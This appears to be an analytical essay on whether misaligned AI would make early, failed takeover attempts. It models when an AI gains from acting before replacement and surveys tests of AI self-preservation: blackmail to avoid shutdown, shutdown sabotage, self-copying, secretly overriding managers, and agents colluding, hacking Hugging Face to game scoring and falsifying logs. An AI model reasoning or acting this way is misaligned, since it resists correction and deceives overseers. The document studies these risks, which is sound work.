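Plans for better security can also lead an AI to act sooner. Suppose governments announce controls that will cut the chance of a later success from 60% to 15%. If the AI also faces a 50% risk of being replaced while it waits, the controls reduce its chance from waiting from 30% to 7.5%, so it does better to act before they take effect. This is the problem of shifting power that Goldstein describes, with the AI as the side that expects to grow weaker.

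The rule leaves out what an AI gains by complying, and those gains could make it more patient. Suppose winning is worth 100 to the AI and the risk of replacement is 90%. Before counting those gains, acting now is worth 10 and waiting is worth 6, so the AI would wait if it could gain more than 4 from its ordinary work in the meantime.

An early victory might also be less secure than a later one. If the AI would hold power longer after a later victory, and so valued that victory twice as much, waiting would be worth 12 instead of 6, and the AI would again wait. People's ability to quickly overthrow a poorly prepared AI might therefore delay its takeover attempt without preventing it.

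### When the successor shares its goals

An AI has less reason to act early if its replacement will have the same goals. If *m* is the chance that the replacement shares the AI's goals and would be just as likely to succeed later, waiting achieves those goals with probability (1 − *k* + *km*)*s*₂. In the example with a 90% risk of replacement, the AI would wait if *m* were more than about 7%. If *m* were 50%, waiting would give the AI a 33% chance of achieving its goals, more than three times the chance from acting now.

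This applies only to an AI that cares about the result and not about achieving it personally. Successors would plausibly often share their predecessors' goals, because developers may build a new model from an old one or train it on the old one's work. An AI that trusted its successor would be less likely to make a hopeless early attempt at takeover. People would then get less warning and might face a much stronger AI with the same goals.

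Some evidence suggests that language models treat related successors differently. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models the test scores of an AI system in use and of a proposed replacement, which scored slightly higher on average. Each model judged 1,000 such cases twice, once as the existing system and once as the replacement. A consistent judge would make the same recommendation both times. Thirteen models favoured whichever system they were playing in more than 40% of cases. The rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4.

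In one model from the Qwen family, the rate fell from 77% to 68% when the researchers described the replacement as a fine-tuned version of the existing system (the same model with some extra training). It rose to 81% when they mentioned a competitor. In another test, which used real product names, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by Gemini 3 Pro 89% of the time, but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 27% of the time.

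These results fit the idea that an AI resists a related successor less than an unrelated one, but they are weak evidence about takeovers. The models might have been playing the role they were given, or repeating what companies say about their own products. Recommending against an upgrade is also very different from attempting a risky takeover to prevent one.

### Tests of models facing shutdown

Researchers have tested more directly how models respond when they learn of plans to shut them down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes an experiment from Anthropic's 2025 study of agentic misalignment, which is harmful behaviour by AI systems that can act on their own. Claude 4 had access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

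Anthropic ran similar scenarios with models from many developers. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (May 2026) reports a highest blackmail rate of 96%, for Claude Opus 4. According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), most of the models resorted to blackmail, corporate spying or something similar when the researchers deliberately removed less harmful options. The high rates therefore show what models did when they had few alternatives, and are weak evidence of how often models would seek such a confrontation.

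Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, tested a simpler kind of resistance. Its researchers asked models to solve a series of maths problems, then warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. In early trials, OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when it had no instruction to allow it, and in 7 of 100 when it did. Claude and Gemini models nearly always complied.

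Thorstad reports results from a later version with 13 models. The three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling them to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. When the instructions said that allowing shutdown took priority over everything else, Grok 4's rate fell to 2%.

The models may have resisted only because they were trying to finish the task. A team at Google DeepMind found that three leading models completely stopped resisting once the instructions explained how to comply. They also stopped when the instructions said that a more capable system would replace them. The rule predicts the opposite for an AI that wants to keep its position, although Palisade had found more resistance when it told models that they would never run again. Thorstad adds that the tests involved one kind of task,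 in which resistance did no significant harm, so they are poor evidence about what an AI would do in a catastrophe.

In 2024, Apollo Research tested OpenAI's o1 in a situation closer to the choice in the rule. The researchers gave o1 a strong goal and let it find messages saying that it would soon be replaced because it was not performing as intended. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* reports that o1 tried to copy itself and interfere with its replacement in about 2% of tests. Even at that low rate, a model that runs millions of times could make many such attempts.

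### Results from newer models

Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has never resorted to blackmail in the original scenarios. It attributes much of the improvement to training on explanations of why some actions are better than others. Training a model only on good behaviour in very similar scenarios cut the rate of harmful actions from 22% to 15%, but adding reasoning about values and ethics cut it to 3%.

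A perfect score is less reassuring if a model detects that it is being tested. The programmer Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's report on Claude Haiku 4.5, which says the model often showed that it recognised the scenarios as tests. Anthropic did not trust the model's behaviour in those scenarios to represent what it would do in a real emergency. Anthropic also acknowledges that its methods cannot yet rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action.

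In a follow-up with newer models, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for other kinds of misbehaviour. In one fictional scenario, managers had overruled an AI research agent's objection to an experiment that would remove parts of a model linked to introspection. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, secretly in 11. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once, and the other ten models never interfered secretly in 200 runs. Several models blocked or changed the experiment without permission but told the team.

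Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that produced failures and refined this one partly on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so Gemini's high rate does not show that it is generally more dangerous. Gemini's output also mentioned that it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 runs. The scenario involved a threat to change a model, not to replace one, but the results show that some recent models will secretly override people in a situation the models object to.

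The largest recent test of shutdown, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), found much less resistance. It inserted orders to stop into recordings of AI agents doing programming work, then observed how seven models continued. The models could check whether an order came from an authorised person. Across 63,000 trials, they failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. The highest rate for any one model on a single set was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B. Some models kept working even after confirming that the order was genuine.

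In a smaller experiment where the models had no way to check orders, Qwen's rate on the same tasks rose to 47.5%, and the rate for Anthropic's Fable 5 rose from zero to 23%. But models that readily obeyed unverified orders were easy to fool. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 trials in which the researchers had hidden a fake order in a file, while Fable 5 stopped in only one. A rogue AI could exploit this weakness by sending fake shutdown orders to AI systems that people were using against it.

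The reasons models gave for not stopping were mostly doubt that the order was genuine or the aim of finishing their work. Kimi K3 treated a warning that its budget was nearly exhausted as a reason to hurry. An AI that reacts this way could act rashly before a deadline even if it did not value its own survival. But Kimi K3 was only rushing to fix a piece of software, and none of these tests measured how often a model would attempt a takeover.

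### Whether weak attempts would come first

People disagree about whether failed takeover attempts would come before a serious one. One view is that very few AI systems would be strong enough to frighten people but too weak to win. A system in this range would probably recognise this and wait until it was stronger. People might then see only minor malfunctions until an AI launched an attack they could not stop.

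Waiting makes sense for an AI only if it expects to survive. Even people who expect few failed takeover attempts accept that an AI with little to gain from waiting might risk an early one.

It would also be much easier for an AI to frighten people than to rule them. Hardly any human could take over a country, but many could kill a large number of people. Similarly, an AI with no chance of governing the world could still steal money, threaten its users or sabotage a hospital. Much of this disagreement is about how alarming an event must be to count as a warning. If it has to change the minds of half of all sceptics, few failures short of an attempted takeover will count. But a series of smaller incidents might persuade people gradually.

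Others expect failed attempts because the most overconfident AI is likely to act first. Suppose 1,000 misaligned AI systems each estimate how long they need to prepare for a takeover. They actually need ten years, and their estimates average ten years with a standard deviation of two. Most would be roughly right, but the lowest estimate would typically be about three and a half years, so the first attempt would come more than six years too early. With ten systems, the lowest estimate would typically be about seven years, and with three, a little over eight.

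This calculation assumes that the systems' errors are independent. If all 1,000 were copies of one model, they might make nearly the same estimate, and the first attempt could come much closer to the right time. Rapid progress could also let a newer AI act first. If developers released an AI two years later that needed only one year to prepare, it could act after three years, before even the most overconfident of the earlier systems.

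An early failed takeover attempt could expose other misaligned AI systems, or lead governments to restrict all advanced AI until they understood what had happened. Systems still waiting to act would then face a higher risk of replacement. If that risk rose from 50% to 90% in the earlier example, all of them would have reason to act immediately. They would probably be badly prepared, but people might have to fight many attempts at the same time.

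If developers trained away every kind of misbehaviour they could see, the AI systems that still had harmful goals would be those that hid them best. People might also wrongly conclude from a few weak takeover attempts that rogue AI was easy to handle.

### How much harm an early attempt could do

The death toll of a failed attempt depends on what the AI can destroy before people stop it, not on how close it comes to ruling. The nineteen hijackers of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people although they had no chance of governing the United States, and the wars that followed killed far more.

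An AI that acts because it faces replacement may also be hard to deter once it has started. If it surrenders, people will probably shut it down, which it already expected before it acted. It therefore loses little by using more destructive methods, unless people have offered it something for giving up.

But an AI that acts early has had less time to copy itself, build robots or gain control of weapons, so people could probably stop it with less damage. Most early attempts would probably do much less harm than even a failed attempt by a well-prepared AI.

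Whether people should accept more failed takeover attempts to prevent a successful one depends on how many people the failed attempts kill. Suppose a successful takeover would kill 4 billion people. In the earlier table, raising the risk of replacement from 80% to 90% lowers the chance of a successful takeover from 12% to 10%, which saves 80 million lives on average. It also raises the chance of a failed attempt from 8% to 90%. The change saves lives overall only if a failed attempt kills fewer than about 98 million people. An early attempt that caused a nuclear war or a severe pandemic could kill more than that, but an attack on a few computer networks would kill far fewer.

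### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, though not a takeover attempt, gives some idea of how AI agents behave when they cause harm together. OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to attack software, and the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored so they could cheat.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records of the agents' work.

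OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work separately. Many had tasks that could not be completed in the intended way. About 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. They had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but believed that the scoring system would also check how they had obtained them. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to look for information about the scoring, and gained access to private records and code.

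The belief that led to the attack was wrong. The scoring system did not check the agents' methods, so they could have passed by submitting their answers. This supports the view that capable AI systems can do harm through bad judgement before any of them could win a serious conflict.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. These doubts rarely changed what the agents did, though one refused to take part and another persuaded a colleague not to email a researcher under false pretences. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent even considered alerting a human, and no agent alerted one.

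Some agents faced a choice much like the one between acting now and waiting. Each had a budget that limited how long it could run. The agents needed volunteers for experiments that could ruin the volunteer's chance of passing, and their recruiters looked for agents whose budgets were nearly exhausted. One agent with a large budget hesitated, but it believed the scoring system would disqualify it anyway and concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

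The agents' behavior was also consistent with the successor exception. The agent that set up the main message board was running out of budget when a newer agent arrived with the same task and much more time. The older agent handed over its notes, and the newer one went on to direct hundreds of others. OpenAI had given these agents a shared goal, so the case does not show that a misaligned AI would trust its successor in the same way.

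Wijk and colleagues had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI systems to analyse it. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and warn that its summaries may have been too charitable. The numbers of agents and messages are therefore more certain than the accounts of why the agents acted.

### Whether people would heed a warning

*Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that people may not learn much from warning shots. An AI weak enough to fail may do nothing that looks like an attempt to conquer the world. If it does cause a disaster, people may blame that system or its users, and companies may argue that the world needs more advanced AI for protection. The supplement points out that the COVID-19 pandemic did not lead to a worldwide ban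 on research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though scientists could not rule out a laboratory leak as its cause.

People have sometimes responded better. Five months after the Chernobyl nuclear disaster of April 1986, governments adopted a convention requiring countries to report nuclear accidents that could affect their neighbours. According to the supplement, a minor AI disaster could lead to strict limits, but only if officials in many countries had already prepared them.

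OpenAI missed some warnings before the attack. Its agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and on 4 July their activity caused a system to fail. OpenAI paused some tests, replaced the system and let testing restart on 7 July, but agents were communicating again the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

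After the attack, OpenAI also stopped some training and announced new security measures, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* explains that the pause covered only reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for the latest models that OpenAI planned to release. OpenAI also postponed its largest planned run of this kind and restricted tests of advanced models that could run code or use outside tools.

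OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* sets out further plans for containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response. The company also delayed its Astra model but has since released it. Axios reported that Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the following weeks that their own models had hacked real systems during testing.

The clearest government response came from California, which sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports the state's claim that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The lawsuit could make companies more careful, but it is much less than the international cooperation that optimists expect after a failed takeover attempt. The attack was not a takeover attempt, so the response to it only partly tests their prediction.

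Some details could also make people take the incident less seriously. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the models were operating with reduced safeguards and that an internal research model was mainly responsible, so someone could reasonably conclude that ordinary products are safer. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available, also took part, although OpenAI had turned off some of its usual protections for the tests.

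Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the attack a major warning and fears it may be the last clear one. She thinks that within six months AI agents will probably be able to maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company, which could eventually lead to a takeover. A commenter on her post suggests a simpler explanation for the attack, that the agents were just trying very hard to complete their task. Even if that is right, later agents might try equally hard to hide from people. In July, the agents learned to falsify parts of their own activity records, and investigators found such changes in about 7% of the records they examined. The agents were trying to fool an automated scoring system and made little effort to hide from humans.
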